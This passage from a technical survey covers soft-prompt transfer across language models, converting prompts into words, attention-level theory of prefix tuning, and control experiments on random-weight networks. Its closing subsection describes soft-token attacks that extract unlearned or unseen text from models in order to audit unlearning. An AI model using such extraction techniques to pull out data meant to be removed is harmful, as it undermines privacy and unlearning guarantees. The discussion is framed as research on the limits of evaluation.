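Lester and colleagues found that prompts transferred more reliably from T5 Large to T5 Base than between two T5 Base models. On SST-2, 75.3% of the prompts from Large beat the average score of random prompts, compared with 54.9% of those from Base, and the scores of prompts from Large varied less. On IMDB, however, the share was slightly lower for prompts from Large, and their scores varied slightly more. From Base to Large, the recycled prompts that beat random ones did so narrowly, while the rest often did much worse. The researchers suggest that better recycling methods might one day transfer knowledge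 from large models to small ones.

Wu and colleagues found that prompts from larger source models transferred worse. On BERT Base, the prompt from RoBERTa Base scored 31.3% and the one from RoBERTa Large 3.8%. On RoBERTa Base, the prompt from BERT Base scored 17.7% and the one from BERT Large 7.6%. They explain this using Khashabi and colleagues' finding that many different prompts can do the same task about equally well. A larger model may allow more of these prompts, so the one that training happens to find is more likely to depend on details of that model.

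RoBERTa Large is a doubtful example because its prompts may have trained badly. They scored only 41.1% on RoBERTa Large itself, below the 46.2% for RoBERTa Base. Bad training can't explain the result for BERT Large, whose prompts scored 52.0% on their own model, the highest of all.

The size of the source model doesn't fully explain Wu and colleagues' results either. They also tested GPT-2, which writes text from left to right instead of filling in blanks. RoBERTa Base's prompts scored about 14% on all three sizes of GPT-2, more than handwritten prompts did. But a prompt from the smallest GPT-2 scored 13.7% on the middle size, 2.3% on the largest and 0.4% on RoBERTa Base.

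The two studies differ in almost every other respect. Lester and colleagues used 100-token prompts on T5, mostly started them from class labels or an earlier prompt, and chose each answer by ranking two label words (verbalizers). Wu and colleagues used five-token prompts, started them from random numbers, and had the model choose each answer from its whole vocabulary. The random start may matter most, because randomly started prompts also recycled worst on T5. Su and colleagues never moved a prompt to a smaller model, so their results can't settle the disagreement.

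## Transfer between related models and model versions

Prompts should transfer more easily between two models if one was trained starting from the other's weights, because the later model inherits the arrangement of the earlier one's embedding table. A prompt trained on one might then work on the other unchanged.

### Copying between models of equal width

Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can Discrete Information Extraction Prompts Generalize Across Language Models?*, tested whether soft prompts transfer between seven models with an embedding width of 768. They trained soft prompts on each model to recall the LAMA facts, then used them unchanged on the other six. In 38 of the 42 pairings, the copied prompts got less than 5% of the answers right, while prompts trained on the target model got 41% to 48%.

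Each of the other four pairings joins a distilled model with its teacher, the larger model whose outputs it was trained to reproduce. For each gap in a text, the distilled model learns the probabilities that the teacher gives to all possible words, which are more informative than the correct word alone. DistilBERT has 66 million weights and its teacher, BERT Base, has 110 million. DistilRoBERTa has 82 million and its teacher, RoBERTa Base, has 125 million.

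| Prompt trained on | Used on | Copied prompt | Prompt trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilRoBERTa | RoBERTa Base | 41.0 | 46.2 |
| RoBERTa Base | DistilRoBERTa | 39.9 | 45.3 |
| DistilBERT | BERT Base | 33.7 | 48.3 |
| BERT Base | DistilBERT | 11.9 | 46.4 |

Rakotonirina and colleagues think that these prompts transferred because the students started training with copies of the teachers' embeddings. A copied prompt then has roughly the same neighbours in both models, and its dimensions match those of the student's embeddings.

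Shared embeddings can't explain why transfer between DistilBERT and BERT Base works so much better in one direction than the other, since both directions involve the same two embedding tables. In the weaker direction, the score is below the 26.9% that would come from always giving the most common answer for each relation. DistilBERT seems to do poorly with any prompt that wasn't made for it. Handwritten prompts score 6.8% on it, compared with 34.8% on BERT Base.

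Prompts made of real words support this reading. The researchers also searched automatically for the five word pieces that worked best on BERT Base. Word pieces avoid mismatched columns because each model looks them up in its own embedding table.

| Target model | Word prompt from BERT Base | Soft prompt from BERT Base |
|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 50.1 | 48.3 |
| DistilBERT | 15.8 | 11.9 |
| RoBERTa Base | 32.3 | 2.3 |
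| BART Base | 29.0 | 1.2 |
| T5 Base | 29.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-2 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

On DistilBERT, the soft prompt did almost as well as the word prompt, so mismatched embeddings probably caused little of the loss. On RoBERTa, BART and T5, the soft prompt lost nearly all of its performance. The word prompt kept more, though its score of about 30% is only slightly better than always giving the most common answer.

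### Tuning a prompt on a distilled copy

Wang and colleagues, who had found that the anchor-word method failed on Llama-2 7B, designed their own method, POST, around distillation. Their motive is privacy. A user with confidential data may not want to send it to the company that runs a large model, and the company doesn't want to give the model away. POST has three steps:

1. The company distils its model into a much smaller one with the same embedding width and gives this to the user.
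2. The user trains a 100-token prompt on the small model and sends back only the prompt.
3. The company trains a new prompt for the large model on public texts, using the small model with the user's prompt as a guide.

The researchers tried this on three models. They reduced RoBERTa Base from 12 layers to 2 (125 million to 53 million weights), GPT-2 XL from 48 layers to 4 (1.56 billion to 205 million) and Llama-2 7B from 32 layers to 2 (6.7 billion to 667 million). Each student started with the embeddings, output layer and a few other layers of its teacher.

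With *f* for a model's output, *s* for the small model and *t* for the large one, the third step adjusts the new prompt *P*ₜ to minimize

$$(1-\alpha)\sum_{x}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_t(P_t,x),\,f_s(P_s,x)\big)+\alpha\sum_{x}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_t(P_t,x)-f_t(x),\;f_s(P_s,x)-f_s(x)\big)$$

where *x* runs over the public texts and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two outputs differ. The left term makes the large model copy the small model's answers. The right term makes it copy the change that the prompt causes in those answers.

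Suppose that, for one review, the small model scores "good" and "bad" equally without the prompt, but scores "good" higher by 1 with it. Without a prompt, the large model already scores "good" higher by 2. The left term would reduce that gap to 1, making the large model less confident in a correct answer, while the right term would increase it to 3. The weight α should therefore be high when the small model is weak or the large one performs well without a prompt. The values used range from 0 for tweets on GPT-2 XL to 1 for IMDB on Llama-2.

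The table gives accuracy on Llama-2 7B with the better of two public datasets. The last column shows what share POST closed of the gap between no prompt and a directly trained prompt.

| Task | No prompt | Copied prompt | POST | Prompt trained on Llama-2 | Small model with its prompt | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 90.0 | 94.8 | 78.8 | 70% |
| Tweets (three-way sentiment) | 44.5 | 41.7 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 54.1 | 60% |
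| AriseTV (topics of TV news) | 76.6 | 54.2 | 86.7 | 93.5 | 77.9 | 60% |
| MPQA (positive or negative opinions) | 53.1 | 33.0 | 87.4 | 92.4 | 83.8 | 87% |

With the other public dataset, POST closed between 18% (AriseTV) and 66% (SST-2) of the gap. It also did less well when the answer was a phrase. For naming the director in a film description, it raised accuracy from 70.8% to 75.7%, while a directly trained prompt reached 92.3%.

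Copying the prompt unchanged did worse than using no prompt on all four tasks, even though the student had started with Llama-2's embeddings. On RoBERTa Base, copying from the student beat no prompt on every task tested but closed only about a fifth to a quarter of the gap. Shared starting embeddings are evidently not enough, and the layers above must also process the prompt similarly. This is less likely when the student has a tenth of its teacher's weights than when it has 60%, as DistilBERT does.

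The large model must have supplied much of the ability seen in POST's results, so they are better evidence about that model than about the contents of the prompt. The small model got 78.8% of SST-2 right, yet the large model guided by it reached 90.0%. In the film-director task, the small model scored only 21.7%, but its prompt still improved the large model's score.

But POST trains a new prompt to have the same effect as the old one, so the old vectors don't need to work in the new model. The public texts may help with this training. For SST-2, the best public texts were IMDB film reviews. A prompt trained on IMDB's labels might do just as well on SST-2, since Su and colleagues found that prompts trained on one sentiment task generally work on others. The main comparison does not include this baseline. The MPQA results give some reason to think that the small model matters, because accuracy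 rose from 53.1% to 76.2% even when the public texts were BoolQ's yes/no questions, which have little to do with judging opinions.

To test the role of distillation, Wang and colleagues trained a second two-layer model on the text of the same books, without Llama-2's outputs. They then repeated the prompt training and the transfer.

| Task | Small model's accuracy, distilled | Small model's accuracy, not distilled | After transfer, distilled | After transfer, not distilled |
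|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 78.8 | 78.2 | 90.0 | 85.4 |
| IMDB | 80.0 | 79.4 | 87.3 | 82.5 |
| Tweets | 54.1 | 54.8 | 61.2 | 45.7 |
| AriseTV | 77.9 | 72.1 | 86.7 | 70.7 |
| MPQA | 83.8 | 84.2 | 87.4 | 81.5 |

The two small models were about equally good at most tasks, but prompts from the distilled one transferred better every time, by 5 to 16 points. The researchers call distillation essential, but that is too strong for SST-2 and MPQA, where prompts from the other model still did much better than no prompt. The comparison is also weak evidence about unrelated models, because both small models started from the same Llama-2 weights.

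The time saved depends on how many prompts share one distilled model. On GPT-2 XL, training and transferring an SST-2 prompt took 409 minutes, compared with 2,660 for training it directly. Distillation took another 1,203 minutes. On AriseTV, a much smaller dataset, POST saved only 223 minutes per prompt, so it would take six prompts of that size to make up for the time spent on distillation.

### Migrating thousands of personal prompts

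Replacing a model is more of a problem when every user has a separate prompt. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Start Over*, studied recommendation systems that represent each user's tastes as a single trained vector. The frozen model predicts a user's rating of a film from that user's vector and a description of the film. All of these vectors stop working when the model is replaced.

They use an adapter, a small feed-forward network that converts any user's vector for the new model. Like Su and colleagues' task-tuned projector, it learns from labelled examples in the target model. In the main test, they moved prompts from a Llama model with 1 billion weights to one with 3 billion.

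| Dataset | Users | Measure | Random prompts | Retrained prompts | Adapter trained on all users | Adapter trained on few users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (film ratings) | 30,287 | error | 1.235 | 0.941 | 0.914 | 0.932 |
| Yelp (business ratings) | 32,850 | error | 1.667 | 1.199 | 1.107 | 1.111 |
| MIND (clicks on news) | 50,000 | AUC | 0.492 | 0.578 | 0.655 | 0.635 |

The error is the root mean square error on a five-star scale, so lower is better. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a clicked article above an unclicked one, and guessing gives 0.5. "Few users" means 2,000 for Amazon and Yelp and 1,500 for MIND. Zhao and colleagues chose them by grouping users with similar prompts and then sampling users whose ratings varied by different amounts. On Amazon, this selection did as well as 6,000 users picked at random.

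Training the adapter on 2,000 Amazon users took 0.48 hours, while retraining all users' prompts took 24 hours. The adapter also had a lower error.

It is surprising that a translated prompt would beat one trained for the model, and Zhao and colleagues had treated retraining as the upper bound. They suggest that a shared adapter learns a more general mapping than thousands of separate prompts can. But the adapter may also be learning the task itself. It has 88.1 million trainable parameters and is trained on ratings from thousands of people, whereas each retrained prompt is trained on one person's ratings, about 39 in the Amazon dataset. The adapter could learn which films most people like and encode this in every prompt it produces.

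The old prompts may therefore have contributed little, as with Su and colleagues' projector. The MIND results don't rule this out, even when AUC is calculated separately for each user. Per-user AUC rose from 0.529 to 0.655, but a model that ranked articles only by popularity could also do better than chance for most users. Zhao and colleagues report no test of the adapter on random vectors or on prompts assigned to the wrong users.

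Their comparisons of source models give indirect evidence that the old prompts matter. They moved prompts among five small models from the Llama, Qwen, StableLM, Phi and Gemma families, training each adapter on 6,000 users. If the adapters did not use their input, the choice of source model would make no difference. On Phi-3-mini, the error was 0.938 with StableLM's prompts, 0.929 with Llama's and 0.922 with both. Using both should give the lowest error, since two prompts per user should hold more information than one, but the differences are only about 1% of the error.

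The researchers also transferred prompts through a chain from Llama to Qwen, Gemma, StableLM and finally Phi-3-mini. The final error was 0.928, no worse than after a direct transfer from Llama. Either the prompts retained the personal information through all four transfers, or each new adapter relearned much of the necessary information from the ratings.

### Old prompts in a newer vision-language model

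The September 2026 study *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* took prompts trained on Qwen3-VL-8B to find objects in images and loaded them into the newer Qwen3.5-9B, without an adapter or further training. The evaluation used 20 datasets from seven domains, scored on a 0–100 scale.

| Domain | Old model, no prompt | Old model with its prompt | Newer model, no prompt | Newer model with old prompt |
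|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 8.6 | 13.8 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| Documents | 7.5 | 15.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |
| Other | 9.1 | 14.3 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Aerial | 6.4 | 12.2 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
| Plants and animals | 25.0 | 28.5 | 26.0 | 25.6 |
| Medical | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Industrial | 8.2 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| All 20 datasets | 10.8 | 14.7 | 9.9 | 10.7 |

The prompts raised the average score by 3.9 points on the old model and 0.8 on the newer one, so about a fifth of the benefit carried over. The paper's figure of 17% comes from comparing the newer model without a prompt to the old model with one. The average gain on the newer model was small because scores rose by an average of 2.9 points on 13 datasets but fell by an average of 3.1 on the other seven.

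Aerial images, plants and animals, and medical scans showed no clear gain. The loss on industrial images may not be real. Elsewhere, the paper reports an average of 11.6 instead of 10.7 for the same transfer, and an industrial score of 4.6, slightly above the newer model's score without a prompt. The overall gain could therefore be either 0.8 or 1.7 points.

Both figures come from single runs. The old model's 14.7 is also somewhat too high, because the test images were used to choose whether the source prompts went before the text or before the image.

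### Putting a prompt into words

If a soft prompt works like an instruction, a verbal version of it might transfer better than its vectors, because every language model can process text. *Your Model Already Knows* presents a way to produce this verbal version. With the soft prompt in place, the old model describes the objects in each training image, then condenses these descriptions into a single instruction. Another model can use this instruction without any soft prompt.

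On the newer model, the raw vectors scored higher than these instructions on 18 of the 20 datasets, averaging 11.6 against 9.3. The largest difference was on a lacrosse dataset, at 17.1 against 7.1. The paper concludes that a description omits some of the information in the vectors.

The comparison is less favorable to the vectors than it looks, because the verbal instructions are easy to beat. They slightly worsened the newer model's score, which was 9.9 without any prompt. They also may not have contained much of the soft prompt. On the old model, they scored 12.5, but instructions written in the same way without the soft prompt scored 12.2. Most of their content came from the training images.

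Reading a prompt from its nearest words sometimes works even less well. When Rakotonirina and colleagues replaced BERT Base's soft prompts with their nearest words, accuracy fell from 48.3% to 1.2%, and prompts for several relations turned into the same words.

In a small experiment in *Your Model Already Knows*, ten vectors trained for addition or multiplication all had the same nearest token, a rare musical symbol. When asked what the vectors meant, the model produced fragments of Hebrew and Greek. When two numbers followed the vectors, as in training, it often named the operation correctly, but it may have been describing what it was about to do with the numbers rather than reading the vectors.

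Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, therefore trained a model to read the vectors alone. They generated 5,500 small classification datasets with five labels each and trained a soft prompt for each one on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then fine-tuned a copy of that model to list a dataset's labels given only its soft prompt. On soft prompts not used in its training, the fine-tuned copy listed 80% of the correct labels on average.

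For a prompt trained to sort sentences about drums, pianos, violins, flutes and guitars, the translator listed all five instruments and added the harp, cello and banjo. This suggests that it detected the general topic, musical instruments, and filled in some of the names from that. Because the five labels in each dataset were closely related, names produced this way would often be correct, so the prompts may not contain the full list.

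Kongsomjit and colleagues also trained a second translator to write instructions for a wider range of tasks. Used as ordinary prompts, its descriptions kept an average of 32% of the soft prompts' performance. A soft prompt's vectors evidently hold some information about the task that can be put into words. The other 68% could come from further information about the task or from adjustments to one model that no description would capture.

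### Does the model already know?

The title *Your Model Already Knows* implies that the prompts elicit an ability the model already has and teach it nothing new. Some gains after training on ten images are large enough to be consistent with this. On paper-parts, a dataset of scientific page layouts, two trained vectors raised the old model's score from 4.4 to 15.9.

On medical images, which the paper treats as the exception, neither soft prompts nor LoRA scored above 1 point, while Grounding DINO, a model built only for finding objects, reached 35.3 after fine-tuning on the same images. The paper infers that the general model lacks medical knowledge. But scores can't test the title's claim if success is taken to show that the model had the knowledge and failure that it didn't.

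Transfer is a more independent test, because a prompt that only elicits an existing ability should also work on another model that has the ability and can interpret the prompt. The results on sports images fit this best, since the old prompts helped the newer model as much as the old one. But that finding depends mainly on the lacrosse dataset, where the prompts' scores on the old model varied widely across three random training seeds (24.1, 13.2 and 11.0).

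In the other domains, the newer model may lack the ability, or it may have it but respond differently to the vectors. Training prompts directly on Qwen3.5-9B would distinguish these cases, because a high score would show that the model has the ability and that the copied vectors failed to elicit it. The paper reports no such prompts, but it does report prompts trained from scratch on Gemma 4 12B, an unrelated model. With those prompts, the average score over eight datasets rose only from 10.0 to 10.8, and three of the scores fell.

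Even on the old model, the prompts averaged only 14.2 with one fixed position, while Grounding DINO averaged 35.7 after fine-tuning on the same ten images per domain. The general model may have had some ability to find lacrosse players and parts of a page, but in most of these domains the prompts brought out far less than a specialized model could learn.

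## Does a prompt recall or add information? Theory and control experiments

Transfer scores alone don't show whether a prompt brings out an ability the model already has or supplies some of it. Mathematical analysis can help by showing what a prompt can change inside a frozen model. Experiments that train prompts on models with random weights help too, because these models have learned nothing that a prompt could bring out.

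### What a prompt changes in one attention layer

Attention is the part of a transformer that passes information between positions in the text. At each position *i*, the layer computes a score for every position *j*. With *e*ᵢⱼ for the exponential of that score, the attention weights *A* and the output *t* are

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e_{ij}}{\sum_r e_{ir}}, \qquad t_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The weights at each position add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the value vectors. The value vector *v*ⱼ holds what position *j* passes on.

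Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, derived what happens when one trained vector stands in front of the input. Position *i* now gives some share *a* of its attention to that vector. The scores between input tokens stay the same, and only the sum in the denominator grows. With *v* for the trained vector's value vector, the new weights and output are

$$A'_{ij} = (1-a)\,A_{ij}, \qquad t'_i = a\,v + (1-a)\,t_i$$

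Suppose a token's attention weights on two input tokens are 0.7 and 0.3, from exponentiated scores of 7 and 3. Adding a prompt with an exponentiated score of 10 raises the total from 10 to 20, so *a* is 0.5. The weights on the two input tokens fall to 0.35 and 0.15, which are still in the ratio 7 to 3.

If the value vectors of the two tokens are (2, 0) and (0, 4), the original output is (1.4, 1.2). A prompt with the value vector (−2, 6) changes it to half of (−2, 6) plus half of (1.4, 1.2), which is (−0.3, 3.6).

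The share *a* can differ between positions and texts, but *v* stays the same, so the prompt can push the output towards *v* more strongly in some places than in others. It can't make a token attend more to one word of the input and less to another. Petrov and colleagues confirmed this on the first layer of LLaMA. Large models run several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, and the formula holds for each.

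With several prompt vectors, *v* becomes a weighted average of their value vectors. The weights could vary with the text, which would let the prompt shift the output in more directions. But in the trained prefixes that the researchers examined, the split of attention among the prompt positions was nearly the same for every input.

An exponential is never zero, so *a* is always above zero and every prompt has some effect. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that in a network made of one standard attention head, every prefix changes the output on at least one input. A random prompt is therefore a different baseline from no prompt.

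### How later layers loosen the limit

The next layer computes its scores from the outputs that the prompt has already shifted, so its attention can change. Petrov and colleagues worked this out for two attention layers with nothing between them. If *a* is the same at every position, the terms that are equal for all *j* cancel, and the second layer's score between *i* and *j* becomes

$$(1-a)^2 \times \text{original score} \;+\; a(1-a)\, b_j$$

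where *b*ⱼ depends on the prompt and on token *j*, but not on token *i*.

Suppose *a* is again 0.5 and the second layer originally gave two tokens weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The difference between their scores was the logarithm of 7/3, or 0.85, and it shrinks to a quarter of that, 0.21. Without the *b* term, the weights would be 0.55 and 0.45. If the *b* term is larger by 1 for the second token, the weights become 0.31 and 0.69, so the second token now has more weight than the first.

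A prompt can therefore make a later layer pay more attention to certain tokens. But the added term doesn't depend on which token is attending, so it can't express a rule about pairs of tokens, such as "attend to tokens equal to yourself". Training the attention weights can add such a rule directly. Real models also have feed-forward networks between attention layers, which can make the prompt's effect more complicated.

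Petrov and colleagues analysed prefix tuning, which puts trained vectors in front of every layer instead of only the first. In a left-to-right model, any soft prompt has an equivalent prefix, so any limit on prefixes also applies to soft prompts.

In BERT, RoBERTa and T5's encoder, however, every position attends to every other. After the first layer, the vectors at the prompt's positions therefore contain information about the input, and *v* is no longer constant. Most of the transfer experiments used these models, and the formula is exact only for their first layer.

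The limit is also on where attention goes, not on how much information a prompt can hold. Kuratov and colleagues got Llama, a left-to-right model, to reproduce hundreds of random words from a single input vector.

### Tests on small models with known abilities

Petrov and colleagues then trained small transformers on sequences of digits, which let them control exactly what each model had learned before they added a prefix. They counted an answer as correct only if the whole output sequence was right.

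The four pretraining tasks in the table are sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding 1 to each digit and adding 2 to each digit. The double histogram replaces each digit with the number of times it occurs, so 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1.

| Model and pretraining | Task for the prefix | Trained prefix | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head, sorting upwards | sorting downwards | 0% | 85% with full fine-tuning |
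| 1 layer, 4 heads, four tasks | each of the four tasks | 90–98% | 22–25% with no prefix |
| 40 layers, four tasks | sorting upwards, then adding 1 | 93% | 0% with no prefix |
| 40 layers, four tasks | double histogram | 1% | 0% with no prefix |
| 4 layers, four tasks | double histogram | 0% | 92% with LoRA |

The second row is a clear case of elicitation. The model had been trained on all four tasks, but its input didn't specify which one to do, so it performed each about a quarter of the time. A single prefix vector was enough to select a task.

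In the first row, the model had learned to attend to small digits first, and a prefix couldn't reverse that. The formula predicts this failure because the model has only one layer, and a prefix needs more than one to affect attention indirectly.

The failures on the double histogram are harder to interpret. The LoRA run trained exactly as many parameters as the prefix and changed only the feed-forward networks. Like the prefix, it left the attention weights fixed and could change attention only indirectly, so fixed attention weights can't be the whole reason the prefix failed. The prefix may be less expressive than LoRA, or gradient descent may have failed to find a prefix that works.

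For this reason, it seems risky to follow Petrov and colleagues' suggestion that if prefix tuning fails on a task, the model probably lacks a skill the task needs. A prompt can easily fail for other reasons, as with the T5 models that scored 0% until Lester and colleagues gave them extra training on plain text.

The third row falls between eliciting and teaching. The model had learned to sort and to add 1 in pretraining, but had never done both to the same sequence. A prefix of 12 vectors per layer got it to combine the two skills.

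The same experiment included a small test of direct reuse. The prefix trained on the combined task scored 0% on both sorting alone and adding alone, and the prefixes for those two tasks scored 0% on the combination. Tasks that certainly share a skill can thus show no transfer, because a prompt that selects one output rules out the others. The failed transfers between task types that Su and colleagues found are therefore weaker evidence that the tasks use separate abilities than they appear.

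### Models that can do anything with the right prompt

For some models, a prompt can contain the entire task. Petrov and colleagues constructed a model in which a single soft token can specify any mapping from an input word to an output word. A three-word vocabulary has 27 such mappings, and a one-word written prompt can select at most three of them.

The soft token (2/3, 1, 1/3) makes the model turn word 1 into word 2, word 2 into word 3 and word 3 into word 1. The model looks up the entry for the input word and multiplies it by 3 to get the number of the output word. The model can already read such a table, and the prompt contains everything specific to this task.

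*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) extended this idea from tables to continuous functions. Each prefix vector stores a location and the function's value there. An input attends most to the locations closest to it, so the output is an average of nearby values. With enough vectors, one attention head can approximate any continuous function of a single input as closely as desired. For sequences of *T* inputs, a transformer with *T* + 2 attention layers is enough.

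This doesn't contradict the attention formula, because the researchers chose weights whose fixed attention pattern suits every function, and the prefix never needs to change it. They say their construction for sequences is "highly unlikely to occur" in transformers trained on real data.

Their bound on the prefix length is also enormous. For an allowed error ε and inputs on a sphere of dimension *m*, it grows as

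$$\varepsilon^{-(10 + 14m + 4m^2)}$$

The smallest dimension the theorem covers is 8, which gives an exponent of 378. Halving the error then multiplies the bound on prefix length by 2³⁷⁸, or about 10¹¹⁴. Much shorter prefixes may be enough, since the researchers don't claim that the bound is tight.

Other results differ mainly in whether they choose the model or the task. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that one specially chosen transformer of finite size can compute any computable function when given the right prompt. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* takes a given single layer and constructs datasets that no prompt of any length can make it memorize. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* shows that one-layer models can approximate any function in a broad class, but that the number of soft tokens needed to memorize an arbitrary dataset can grow exponentially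 with the required precision.

In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) weaken the objection that universal models need special weights. They prove that a single attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate any sufficiently smooth function given a suitable soft prompt. They calculate the prompt by solving a system of linear equations rather than training it.

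With that prompt, the layer behaves like a classical statistical method that predicts a weighted average of known values, giving more weight to closer points. The network contains no information about the function, so the prompt must supply it. This requires a long prompt, a wide network or prompt vectors with very large values.

A frozen model can therefore run a task stored entirely in its prompt. Experiments are needed to determine whether gradient descent produces such prompts for real language models. Petrov and colleagues guess that prompts can teach new ways of processing single tokens, while the model moves information between tokens using attention patterns it learned in pretraining.

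### Facts recovered from a model that knows none

The random-prompt control puts an untrained prompt into a trained model. The opposite control trains a prompt on a model with random weights. Since that model has learned nothing, any success must come from the prompt's training data.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, ran this control on the LAMA facts that Wu and colleagues later used for prompt translation. For each relation, such as place of birth, they trained about five soft tokens on 800 facts and used another 200 for validation. The test set contained none of these facts. Researchers had generally assumed that a trained prompt could only help the model recall what it knew, since knowing where Dante was born shouldn't help anyone guess where John Donne was born.

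The training facts helped predict the test facts. Always giving the most common training answer for each relation got 17.3% of the test facts right. A simple classifier that also used the words in the subject's name got 24.6%. It learned, for example, that anything with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA.

Soft prompts learned some of this too. On a version of the test that suited several models, trained prompts scored 50.8% with BERT Base and still scored 19.9% with the same architecture and random weights. The next table compares six relations on the main test, in percent.

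| Relation | BERT, handwritten prompt | BERT, trained prompt | Random weights, trained prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 25.4 | 86.3 | 72.3 |
| Position played on a team | 0.5 | 44.0 | 41.7 |
| Native language | 72.2 | 86.8 | 60.1 |
| Manufacturer | 85.5 | 87.3 | 8.9 |
| Capital | 62.1 | 61.3 | 0.0 |
| Place of birth | 21.1 | 20.6 | 0.3 |

On the continent relation, a trained prompt raised BERT's score by 61 points over the handwritten prompt, but this gain is weak evidence that BERT already knew the continents. Antarctica is the correct answer for 72% of the places in this relation, and the trained prompt led BERT to put Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, there too. A prompt trained on the random model also got exactly 72% right.

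For capitals and birthplaces, by contrast, the random model got almost no answers right, so BERT's correct answers must mostly come from its pretraining. The trained prompt did no better than the handwritten one on these relations.

Tests on the random model probably underestimate how much a prompt can learn from its training data, because prompts are harder to train on that model. For example, product names often contain the manufacturer, as in "BMW E9". A prompt trained on the random model didn't learn this pattern and scored 8.9%, but training all of the model's weights gave 70.2%.

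Zhong and colleagues therefore divided the test facts into an easy set and a hard set. They counted a fact as easy if the word-based classifier or a randomly initialized BERT could predict it after training on the same data.

| Prompt | Easy facts (10,546) | Hard facts (23,493) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| Trained soft prompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

Training gained 34.1 points on the easy facts and 8.7 on the hard ones. Given the sizes of the two sets, roughly two thirds of the extra correct answers were on easy facts. The gain on hard facts is better evidence of recall, though the researchers warn that subtler patterns might predict some of those facts too. BERT may also have already known many of the easy facts.

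Trained prompts scored 52.7% on BERT Large, slightly more than on BERT Base. In the control with random weights, BERT Large scored 19.3%, slightly less than BERT Base. The larger model's advantage therefore doesn't seem to come from a greater capacity to learn from the prompt's training data.

It also weakens the evidence from prompt translation. Wu and colleagues' translated prompt scored 31.3% on these facts with BERT Base, while their random prompts scored zero. A prompt that carried over only the most common answers might score around 20%, so only about 11 points of the result are convincing evidence of transfer.

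The words in a prompt can shift a model's answers in the same way as trained vectors. Changing "has the position of" to "has the position of a" raised the share of people BERT labeled as bishops from 9.5% to 50.9%, although only 27.3% were bishops.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar result for GPT-2 with random weights. Trained prefixes did barely better than always giving the most common label, but still did far better than chance.

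### Steering untrained networks on coin flips

In these studies, prompts on random models mostly learned which answer is common. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* that such prompts can do more if the task is simple enough. They trained small networks to predict coin flips, where they could calculate the best possible prediction and compare it with the network's.

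Each pretraining sequence contained 100 flips of a coin with a randomly chosen bias. The best strategy is to start without a preference and learn from the flips. After *n* flips with *h* heads, the ideal probability of heads on the next flip is

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

For a network that has learned this rule, a prompt of ordinary flips works as evidence about the coin. Suppose the target is a coin that lands on heads 20% of the time. Six flips with one head give a prediction of 2/8, or 25%, and six flips without a head give 12.5%, so no prompt of six flips gives 20%. Eight flips with one head give exactly 20%, but if the next flip is a head, the prediction rises to 3/11, or 27%.

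A soft prompt of six vectors did better than the best sequence of six flips. The researchers trained it for 1,000 steps with 256 sequences of 50 flips per step, then tested it on 2,048 sequences of 200 flips. With the soft prompt, both a one-layer transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads its input one step at a time, made optimal predictions. The vectors evidently put the networks into a state that no six flips could produce.

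No soft prompt produced optimal predictions when the coin's probability of heads was either 20% or 80%. After 12 heads in 20 flips, the coin is almost certainly the 80% one, so the optimal prediction for heads is about 80%. The rule learned in pretraining gives 13/22, or 59%. Evidence about a coin of unknown bias can narrow the network's estimate around a single value, but it can't rule out every bias except 20% and 80%.

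The theory behind this limit covers only prompts made of real flips, so the limit might not have applied to soft prompts. Soft prompts improved the predictions but still fell short, even when lengthened from 6 to 25 vectors. Training all the weights fixed this, as did using LoRA on the transformer. This supports the view that a prompt mainly selects among things a model has learned.

However, Genewein and colleagues also trained soft prompts for networks with random weights. A prompt of six vectors (768 numbers) made an untrained transformer predict nearly optimally for both coins of random bias and the two-coin problem. The prompt had to do more than favor a common answer, because good predictions in these tasks depend on the earlier flips.

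Even with random weights, a transformer's attention layers average over earlier positions, and the average of earlier flips is close to what the task requires. Soft prompts had very little effect on an untrained LSTM, possibly because it has no attention layer. The researchers conclude that fairly complex procedures are "easily available" in an untrained transformer.

The performance of the prompts on the untrained transformer fell quickly beyond 50 flips, the length used to train them. On the pretrained networks, the single-coin prompt remained nearly optimal up to 200 flips. Both approaches performed well at the training length, so testing on longer sequences helped to distinguish a learned ability from an improvised one.

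The experiment shows that a high score from a frozen network with a tiny prompt doesn't by itself prove that the network already had the ability. It doesn't suggest that a prompt could teach a randomly initialized RoBERTa to recognize entailment, because predicting coin flips is far simpler than understanding language, and these prompts had 12.8 million flips to learn from.

### Random strings and the distance to a behaviour

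The same problem affects tests of unlearning methods, which try to remove particular training data from a model. An auditor might train soft prompts to make the model output the targeted text, and treat success as a sign that the model still contains it.

*Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models that had trained on certain texts, models that had then unlearned them, and models that had never seen them. About three soft tokens were enough to extract the texts in every case, with no statistically significant difference in difficulty, so extracting a text this way doesn't show that a model was trained on it. Optimized soft prompts could even make a model output random strings it had never seen, and the information in those strings must have come from the prompts.

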